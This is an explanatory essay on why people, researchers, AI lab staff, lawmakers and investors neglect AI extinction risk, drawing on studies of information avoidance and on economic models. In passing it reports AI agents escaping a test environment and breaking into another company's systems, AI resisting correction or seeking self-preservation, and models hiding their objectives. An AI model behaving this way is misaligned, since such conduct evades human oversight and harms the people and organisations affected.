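Much of the news satisfies this kind of curiosity, since a reader in Ohio can do very little about a war in Europe. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) reports that just under 46% of people across 46 countries are very or extremely interested in news. That share is 13 points lower than in 2021, but still far larger than the share who could act on what they read.

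Curiosity makes the neglect of AI risk harder to explain. If people follow distant wars they cannot affect, having little influence cannot be the only reason they don't read about human extinction. Part of the reason may be that a war is easier to follow than an argument about whether a capable AI system would resist correction. People may also avoid news about AI because they expect it to be bad, or they may never have heard of the risk.

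### Refusing free information

Some people give up money to stay ignorant, which neither the effort of learning nor a lack of influence over the outcome can explain. In the herpes experiment, 16% of participants would give up $10 to avoid the result for the sexually transmitted virus, but only 5% would do so for a related virus that most of them considered less serious. Avoiding either result cost the same, and a result about a more serious disease should be more useful, so dread most likely explains the difference.

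Fear is a less common reason for missing information in ordinary life. Golman and colleagues describe a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18% never went back for the result, and 23% of that group said they had been afraid of it. So about 4% of those tested said that fear kept them from learning the result.

In *Measuring Information Preferences*, Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2019) measured how often people prefer not to know. Most of their 13 questions described a situation and asked whether the participant would want certain information. In the first study, 380 people declined the information in 32% of their answers. About a fifth did not want to know whether they had a high risk of Alzheimer's disease, and half did not want to know how much richer or poorer they would be if they had chosen a different retirement fund.

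Some of these answers may reflect indifference. The four possible answers ran from "definitely don't want to know" to "definitely want to know", and none was neutral, so people who didn't care either way had to choose a side.

One question in a later study of 1,430 people described the job losses that AI was likely to cause and asked whether participants would want to know if automation threatened their own job in the next ten years. Only about 15% said no, whereas about 42% did not want to know how much of their working time they spent on things they weren't proud of. People do not seem especially averse to bad news about AI when it is personal and they can use it to plan a career.

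At the end of a survey, Ho and colleagues also gave some participants a real choice of whether to visit a website about how climate change would affect the weather and wildlife where they lived. Of those offered the website in the first round, 65% declined, compared with 37% of those offered it in the second round two weeks later. Participants were randomly assigned to a round, and dread of climate change is unlikely to have fallen enough in two weeks to explain the difference. Something about the occasion, such as how much of a hurry people were in, probably mattered more. Reading the website also took time, so some people may have declined to save time rather than to avoid the information.

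People who wanted to know more in the imagined situations were also more likely to accept the real offers. They tended to be slightly more curious and slightly less neurotic than others, so someone who declined an offer might have felt a lot of dread or very little curiosity.

### Several motives at once

Kelly and Sharot tried to measure how much each motive matters to each person. They asked participants whether they would want to know each of 40 things, such as how their friends and family rated their intelligence. Participants then rated how useful each answer would be, how they would feel if they knew it or never found out, and how often they thought about the subject. Kelly and Sharot used this last rating to estimate how much the answer would add to a person's understanding, on the theory that people connect new facts to ideas they already use.

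All three motives helped predict what people wanted to know, but their importance varied with the subject. The table shows the share of participants for whom each motive dominated, meaning it had at least 1.25 times the weight of either of the others.

| Subject | Usefulness | Feeling | Frequency of thought | No dominant motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own character | 20% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Finance | 43% | 18% | 20% | 20% |
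| Health | 58% | 20% | 11% | 11% |

A theory based only on usefulness would therefore describe many people fairly well when they decide whether to seek information about their health, but few of them when the information is about their own character. Kelly and Sharot did not ask about shared catastrophes, and most people have less use for information about those than for medical results.

The role of frequent thought suggests that neglect can also sustain itself. Someone who never thinks about AI risk has little wish to learn about it, so they come across little that would make them think about it. This can happen without dread or any judgement about whether the information is useful.

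These results depend on what people said they wanted to know, and the same people rated how useful the answers would be. Someone who is curious about a question may call its answer useful for that reason, which would make usefulness look more important than it is.

### Why people avoid the news

News avoidance looks like refusal on a very large scale. The Reuters Institute asked 97,520 people in 48 countries and territories whether they found themselves "actively trying to avoid news these days". In 2026, 42% said they did so sometimes or often, up from 29% in 2017.

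The reasons people give for avoiding the news suggest more than one explanation. *Ten talking points from the Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2025* reports that 39% cited the effect of news on their mood in the previous year's survey and 31% said they felt overwhelmed. Avoiding news because of its effect on mood suggests defensive avoidance, while feeling overwhelmed sounds more like a response to how much attention the news takes. People also get news on their phones without looking for it, so they may have to switch off alerts to save attention. Deliberately avoiding the news can therefore be a form of rational inattention.

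Powerlessness could explain either answer. A story about a distant war may depress a reader because she can do nothing about it, and she may feel overwhelmed because so many stories are like that. If she gives her mood as the reason, the survey will not show that powerlessness caused it.

Recent changes in news avoidance don't show which explanation is right either. In early 2026 avoidance rose by nine points in Norway and seven in Denmark, and the Reuters Institute thinks the crisis over the future of Greenland probably contributed. Every explanation predicts this increase, because the coverage was heavy and alarming and an ordinary Dane had little influence over the outcome.

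There are more general reasons to distrust what people say about avoiding information. Ho and colleagues suspect that people don't like to think of themselves as avoiders but can easily find excuses for avoiding information in a particular case. They compared their own questions, which described specific situations, with an older questionnaire of general statements such as "I would rather not know how others perceive me". Answers to their own questions predicted whether people declined the real offers, but agreement with the general statements did not. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), the institute's director, Mitali Mukherjee, describes news avoidance as being as much an attitude as a behaviour, so someone who claims to avoid the news may still watch it every evening.

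### Believing what is pleasant

A person who has never studied a danger can still be sure that it is nonsense. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), the economist Bryan Caplan offers an explanation that he calls rational irrationality. He argues that people get satisfaction from some beliefs, for example because they are comforting or because their friends share them, and that they weigh this satisfaction against the harm they would suffer from being wrong. They think carefully when a mistake would hurt them badly, but believe what they like when it wouldn't hurt them at all.

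A false belief can cost the person who holds it almost nothing. The selfish voter in the earlier example had $100,000 at stake but only a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. If a false belief about AI makes her vote for the worse candidate, it costs her about a sixth of a cent on average. She is better off with the belief if the comfort it gives her is worth more to her than that. By contrast, a man who keeps his savings in the cellar because he believes the river never floods could lose them.

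Caplan and Downs both start from the small influence of a single vote, but Caplan adds that voters enjoy holding some beliefs. Downs's voter has no opinion worth defending and would accept a correction if it took no effort, whereas Caplan's voter would resent losing a belief she enjoys. Her neglect is therefore more than ignorance, and a short, clear leaflet would not end it.

The two theories also predict different mistakes. Ignorant people who don't prefer any particular belief should err in every direction, while people who believe what they like should tend to err in the same direction. Caplan compared Americans' views on the economy with those of economists and found that the public did tend to err in particular directions, such as by overestimating the harm from foreign trade. But ignorant people can also err in the same direction if the news they hear without effort is slanted, as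 Downs expected it to be.

Caplan's theory works even if people cannot simply choose their beliefs, as long as they check a welcome conclusion less carefully than an unwelcome one. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this. Participants were told only the smallest and largest possible number of red balls in an urn, and said how much they would pay for a gamble that they would win if a red ball came out. They offered more after learning that the smallest number was higher than they had thought, but did not change their offers after learning that the largest number was lower. They had already received this bad news, so they could not have ignored it to save the effort of finding it. They also ignored it when a mistake could cost them money, which Caplan's theory does not predict.

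PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, a page from a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, similarly argues that people dismiss warnings about AI because it is more comforting to believe the warnings come from a conspiracy or a cult than to accept that they are true. It also gives a reason unrelated to comfort, which is that people have often predicted the end of the world and been wrong every time. That record is weak evidence, but someone could sincerely find it convincing.

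A person can be confident that there is no danger without having a motive to dismiss it. Because examining a belief takes time and effort, they may stay confident in a mistaken one, such as a childhood belief that machines only do what people tell them. But this doesn't explain how they became so confident.

It is hard to tell from polls how common confident dismissal is. In the Quinnipiac survey, 11% of Americans were not concerned at all that AI could threaten human survival, but some of them may have thought the danger was real and worrying was pointless. The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is better evidence, since people often enjoy agreeing with their own side, but it could also arise because the two groups follow different news. A better method would be to ask people for a probability and then offer them a bet on a related question that will be settled within a year,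 such as whether an AI system will pass a particular test. If their confidence disappeared when money was at stake, that would support Caplan.

### What happens when people read about AI risk

Experiments can remove the effort of finding information by giving it to people directly. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Participants remained more concerned about the immediate harms.

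If people mainly defended themselves against the idea of catastrophe, the headlines should have had little effect or made them less concerned. Concern rose instead, which suggests that some of the earlier lack of concern came from not having heard much about the danger. But participants couldn't avoid the headlines, so the experiments can't show how many people would have skipped them in a newspaper. A rise in concern just after reading may also fade, and it does not mean that anyone will act.

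Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on avoidance. They explain the weak response to extinction messages partly through terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention at first, but most people then dismiss it. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from the theory and have no direct experimental evidence that it holds for warnings about AI.

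Some of their own results also count against it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both were about mass death. Messages about children did better still, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up, rather than avoided, the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. A defender of the theory could reply that people fear their own death differently, but the message test was not designed to check this.

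Having little influence over extinction would also lead people to respond weakly to messages about it, even if they did not fear death. Individuals can protect themselves or their families from some other harms, but not from extinction. Suppose a parent spends an evening reading about chatbots and children, and this has a 1 in 10 chance of leading her to take a precaution that averts a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm to her child. If she values avoiding that harm at $1 million, the evening is worth $100 to her. Similarly, someone worried about their job can retrain. People may also be more willing to sign a petition for age limits on chatbots than one to prevent extinction, because they think it has a better chance of succeeding.

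However, an individual's small influence does not explain why the message about weapons of mass destruction did better than the one about extinction, since one person can do little about either risk. People may have found the weapons easier to believe in. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction by AI seems abstract because nobody has experienced anything like it. A message that seems abstract can fail even if its readers feel neither frightened nor powerless.

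### Fear without a remedy

Having little influence over a risk can also cause defensive avoidance, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they give it no more thought. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. They try to control the danger if they believe both, and otherwise try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation.

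A resident without a working barrier may therefore stop reading about the river because she is afraid or because the report can't help her. In either case, she might start again if the council found a barrier that worked. A survey could find that people who feel powerless read less, and an experiment could show that giving them influence makes them read more, but neither result would show which reason was typical.

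PauseAI describes both reactions, warning that people deny the risk because they don't like to think about death, and that those who take it seriously may feel as if they had received a cancer diagnosis. It tells readers that they can help by writing letters, protesting or donating. That advice makes sense under either explanation, so its success would not show which one is right.

The explanations make different predictions when a danger becomes more frightening but a person's influence over it stays small. If people ignore the danger only because they can do nothing about it, more fear should make no difference. In Witte's model, more fear should make them avoid thinking about it more. The surveys around *The Day After* only partly support Witte's model, because viewers felt less able to do anything about nuclear war but more willing to try.

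### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would vary effort, influence and unpleasantness independently. Suppose researchers let participants choose which of two AI safety organisations receives a real $10,000 donation, and offer them information about the risk and the organisations' work. They offer half the participants a page that takes a minute to read, and the other half a long report with the same useful facts.

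The researchers could vary influence by carrying out the choice of one randomly picked member of a group of either 3 or 3,000. Suppose a participant values sending the money to the better organisation at $30, and the information has an even chance of correcting her choice. The information is then worth $5 to her in the small group and half a cent in the large one. If reading the page takes effort worth 25 cents and reading the report takes effort worth $10, she should read the page in the small group and nothing in the other conditions.

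To vary unpleasantness, half the participants would get a plain version of the information. The others would get the same facts, but an account of how a family dies would replace a passage of similar length. Participants would know which version they had before deciding whether to open it. The distressing version would be no more useful for choosing an organisation.

Finally, everyone who had not opened the information would see their assigned version of the one-minute page, unless they gave up 50 cents of their fee to look at a blank screen for a minute instead. Skipping the page would save no time, so someone who merely found it useless would have no reason to pay.

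| Change | If only effort and influence matter | If dread matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Long report instead of one page | Fewer people open it | Fewer people open it |
| Group of 3 instead of 3,000 | More people open it | More people open it |
| Distressing version instead of plain | No change | Fewer people open it, especially in the large group |
| Chance to pay 50 cents to skip the page | Nobody pays | Some people pay, especially for the distressing version in the large group |

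An experiment that varied only effort and influence could not separate the explanations, because both predict the same results. The deciding evidence would come from people with little influence who could read a short page. If 5% of them paid to skip the plain version and 10% paid to skip the distressing one, the experiment would need about 435 people in each condition, or about 3,500 across eight conditions, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

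A participant in the small group who can influence the donation might still think that neither organisation could prevent an AI catastrophe, and so feel as helpless as someone in the large group. The researchers should ask participants beforehand how much good they expect the money to do. They should also let people pay to see the page, because some would find the distressing version more interesting, and their curiosity could offset other people's dread in the average.

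## Do the people with most influence over AI attend to its risks?

An engineer at an AI company has more influence over AI than a voter and already knows much of what a voter would have to learn. If people neglected the risks of AI only because studying them takes time and effort and their own influence is small, we would expect engineers, company leaders and lawmakers to study those risks much more closely than the public does. We would expect the same of investors if the risks threaten their money.

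### How far small influence excuses an employee

One argument extends the voter's excuse to people with a bigger stake in AI. On this view, members of the public can reasonably ignore the risk because nothing they do is likely to change it. A typical shareholder in Nvidia or in Google's parent company, Alphabet, has just as little influence, so even a modest profit is reason enough to dismiss the danger. An employee of an AI laboratory gains much more from AI and has slightly more influence, but one who adds 0.001% to the risk of extinction might still reasonably round that to zero. Only a few company leaders, senior politicians and key employees have too much influence to round it to zero, and some of them may be reckless enough to accept the danger for their own gain.

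It makes sense for a selfish employee to round a small risk from her work down to zero. If she values her own life at $10 million, an extra 0.001% chance of dying costs her $100. If her job will earn her $1 million more than the next best one, learning of this risk would not make her quit, so the information would be worth nothing to her.

But among 8 billion people, the same 0.001% amounts to 80,000 deaths on average. At $1 million a life, that is $80 billion of harm, so the employee should give up the extra $1 million if she gives strangers more than one 80,000th of the weight she gives herself. The voter in the earlier example had to give strangers about 120 times more weight than that for studying to be worth the effort, so the employee must be far more selfish than the voter to have the same excuse. Even if the 0.001% is a proportional increase in a 10% risk, the average is still 8,000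 deaths.

The company might replace the employee if she quit, and if her replacement did 99% as much harm, quitting would save only 800 lives on average. She might also do safety research that lowers the risk. But if she doesn't know whether her work helps or harms, she has a reason to find out. Suppose she thinks it equally likely to raise the risk by 0.001 percentage points or to lower it by as much. Her average effect is zero, but if she would quit on learning that her work was harmful, and nobody replaced her, finding out would save 40,000 lives on average.

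### Staff at the laboratories

Many staff at AI laboratories evidently do not treat the risk as zero. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Signing takes little time, though, and the total doesn't show what share of staff had studied the risk.

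Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he thought staff at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to build superintelligence first, because their rivals would be less careful. If he is right, only the OpenAI staff were inattentive, since those at Anthropic were taking the risk knowingly.

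Staff at the two companies have similar influence and similar access to information, so if Coxon is right, something else must explain the difference, possibly recruitment. Anthropic's founders say they set it up largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers, so it probably attracts people who already worry about those dangers.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that more senior employees are more concerned. The theory predicts this pattern if seniority brings influence. But this is one person's impression, and senior staff may have been worried before they had any influence. Marks also said that many staff "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026), and better information about the risk would not help them do so.

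### What AI researchers know

Most AI researchers do not build the most advanced systems, so they have less influence than staff at the laboratories that do, but they should find the arguments about risk easier to follow than the public does. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew ideas from machine learning and AI safety research. Field had emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine learning conference. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

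| Idea | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

The first three ideas come from general machine learning and the last three from AI safety. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values, and scalable oversight means ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things, such as their own survival, as means to those goals. It is central to the argument that a capable system might resist correction, but only 21% of these experts knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it.

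Experts are often unfamiliar with specialised terms even outside AI safety, as their responses about general machine learning ideas show. People may also know an argument without knowing its name. Although 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, and 42% thought artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about.

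People who were less familiar with instrumental convergence were more likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The difference was larger for scalable oversight. Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well, and safety researchers probably made up a good part of that group.

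Field suggests that researchers may be sceptical because they do not know the arguments. Their scepticism could also be the reason they have not learned them. A researcher who is confident that general AI is a century away has little reason to read about its dangers, just as the neighbour who puts the chance of a flood at 2% has little reason to read the hydrology report.

The survey included a small experiment in which participants read one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on opinions. This is slight evidence against ignorance as the cause, but only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, and people learn little about a subject from five minutes of reading. A better study would follow new doctoral students for several years and record whether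 their concern changed before or after they read about the risks.

The respondents from industry were slightly more likely than the academics to call the risks overstated. One might expect the opposite if influence led people to take the risks more seriously, but the survey included fewer than 20 people from industry, and they may not have worked on the most advanced systems.

Field's respondents also answered well before the advances of 2026. In the newer survey that Sandle reported in November, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Probably fewer researchers now think the danger is too distant to matter, but favouring a slowdown doesn't show that they know the arguments any better.

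### Companies that know the danger

The leaders of the AI companies are aware of its risks. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei and three other Anthropic leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction (Future of Life Institute, 2025), so they had acknowledged the risk before that September's warnings, which some people dismissed as marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

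In its prospectus, the document that a company must publish before selling shares, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks of all kinds take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The length is poor evidence that Anthropic attends to catastrophe, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and many of these are mundane, such as losing key staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and plays the danger down (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

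One way to tell inattention from informed risk-taking is to ask whether better information would change the decision. Competition can stop it from making a difference. Suppose two companies can each race or slow down. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both race, 9% if only one does and 2% if neither does. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100, getting ahead of its rival as a gain of 10, and falling behind as a loss of 10. The table shows one company's average result.

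| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Company races | −10 | +1 |
| Company slows down | −19 | −2 |

Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. Suppose a new report doubles all three probabilities. If the rival kept racing, a company would still do worse by slowing down (−28) than by racing (−20). But if the rival slowed down, the company would do better by slowing down too (−4) than by racing (−8). The report would therefore be useful only if each company could trust the other to slow down.

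The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept that no laboratory can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that pacing development would be in everyone's interest. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

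Limited liability gives companies another reason to take the risk. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, which is the most its shareholders could lose. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $1 million, extinction would do $8,000 trillion of damage, 4,000 times as much. The prospectus also warns that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the earlier model of the waterworks, a cap on losses led the manager to think less about floods. Anthropic's leaders have thought a good deal about catastrophe, so the cap does more to explain why they accept the risk than why they would overlook it.

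Leaders who attend to the general danger may still overlook a particular weakness, as Tepco overlooked the need for instructions on venting a reactor without electricity. In August 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some of its work on advanced models, but on 28 August it began training a significantly more powerful one.

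Paying attention may also become harder for the companies. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could lose sight of its own operations as its models write more of its code and do more of its research. It adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are. One of the main advantages insiders have over the public is that they can learn about the risks more easily, and these changes would reduce that advantage.

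### Lawmakers

Suppose a law would reduce the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and a senator has a 1 in 100 chance of casting the deciding vote on it. Her vote would save 80,000 lives on average, the same number that the laboratory employee puts at risk. But if she values her own life at $10 million, the vote is worth only $100 to her. If she values another term at $1 million, and supporting the law would reduce her chance of re-election by a tenth of a percentage point, her support would cost her $1,000. A selfish senator would therefore ignore the danger unless her voters cared about it.

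Lawmakers have little reason to expect many voters to attend to AI's risks. Few of the senior congressional staff surveyed in April expected AI to be among voters' top issues. The survey measured what staff believe about voters, not what staff or their employers consider important, but it suggests why a member of Congress who wants to be re-elected might study prices before AI.

Some lawmakers pay attention to AI's risks. Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and in September 2026 arranged a briefing for senators on the dangers of AI, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. His proposal doesn't show how much time other senators or their staff spend on the subject, or how well they understand it. Attendance at the briefing and the number of technically trained staff in each office would be better evidence.

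Lawmakers also get information about AI without having to look for it. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that AI might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and Altman has discussed slowing development with White House officials. At least some lawmakers have therefore had warnings for years, so their inaction is more likely to come from giving the danger low priority than from never having heard of it. But company leaders have their own interests, and Downs expected information that people get without looking for it to be slanted. Working out which parts to believe takes staff time.

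### Why investors may not look

Even with a billion dollars at stake, an investor may have less reason to study the risk of human extinction than the risk of smaller disasters. Suppose two investments each cost $100 and pay out in 2050. If investors come to expect a 20% chance of extinction before then, both are worth only $80, because nobody would be alive to use the money if extinction happened. Neither becomes a better buy than the other. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out at the same time does not depend on the chance of extinction. Studying that chance can therefore help an investor decide how much to save, but not which of the two assets to buy. Investors have good reason to study smaller disasters, such as a large cyberattack, because these might ruin one company and enrich another.

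Anthropic's shareholders will also have little influence over how the company handles the risk. Mowshowitz reports that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of shares. An outside investor who reads all 93 pages can decide whether to buy, but can do little to change the company's plans.

Investors can try to bet on extinction through interest rates. In a post on the EA Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that people who expected the world to end would save less and borrow more, which would push interest rates up. People who expected AI to make everyone rich would do the same, because they would have less need for savings. Both effects appear in a standard formula:

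r = ρ + σg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ (sigma) measures how strongly people prefer steady spending over time. ρ (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future, which includes their chance of dying. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% increases the interest rate from 3% to 31%.

At the end of 2022, the actual rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. The model in the post predicted 2.8% if investors saw no prospect of AI that would transform the economy, and 5.9% if they believed a well-known forecast of when it would arrive. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors either did not expect such AI for decades or were badly wrong. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), adds evidence that higher expected growth raises long-term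 rates. But the model also implies that rates are a poor measure of fear of catastrophe in particular. Increasing the chance that transformative AI would cause extinction from 0 to 100% raised the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

An investor who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but she gains nothing if extinction comes before she can collect. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund holding long-term bonds by about 60%, so a $100 bet against the fund would gain about $60. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, rates would rise only if investors saw it coming, and the bet loses $3 if there is no extinction. The bet is then worth making only if investors would notice at least 45% of such catastrophes in time for her to collect.

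Borrowing avoids this problem because the borrower gets the money up front. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct within a year. If she borrows $10 at no interest, she will repay only $5 on average. But someone who puts the chance at 2% a year gains only if she can borrow at less than about 2% above inflation, and lenders rarely offer households such low rates.

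Andrews and Farboodi later tested how bond markets respond to news about AI. They examined yields on American government bonds (the returns investors earn from them) around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. If the releases had made investors expect either extinction or explosive growth, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

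In the simplest model, this means that each release either lowered expected growth or made investors think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, was less likely. The drop in likelihood would be about 0.1 percentage points a year for each release, which Andrews and Farboodi consider surprisingly large, and they discuss several other explanations. In a model by Caleb Maresca, interest rates fall to nearly zero even as AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains go to people who own risky assets and the people who buy safe bonds expect to miss out. Kung, Lustig and Paron argue instead, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), that faster growth would increase tax revenue much more than spending, which would make government bonds safer.

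Investors are evidently paying attention to AI, but these movements in yields do not show whether they are thinking about catastrophe. An investor who had never considered extinction might hold the same bonds as one who had studied it and found no way to profit from what she knew.
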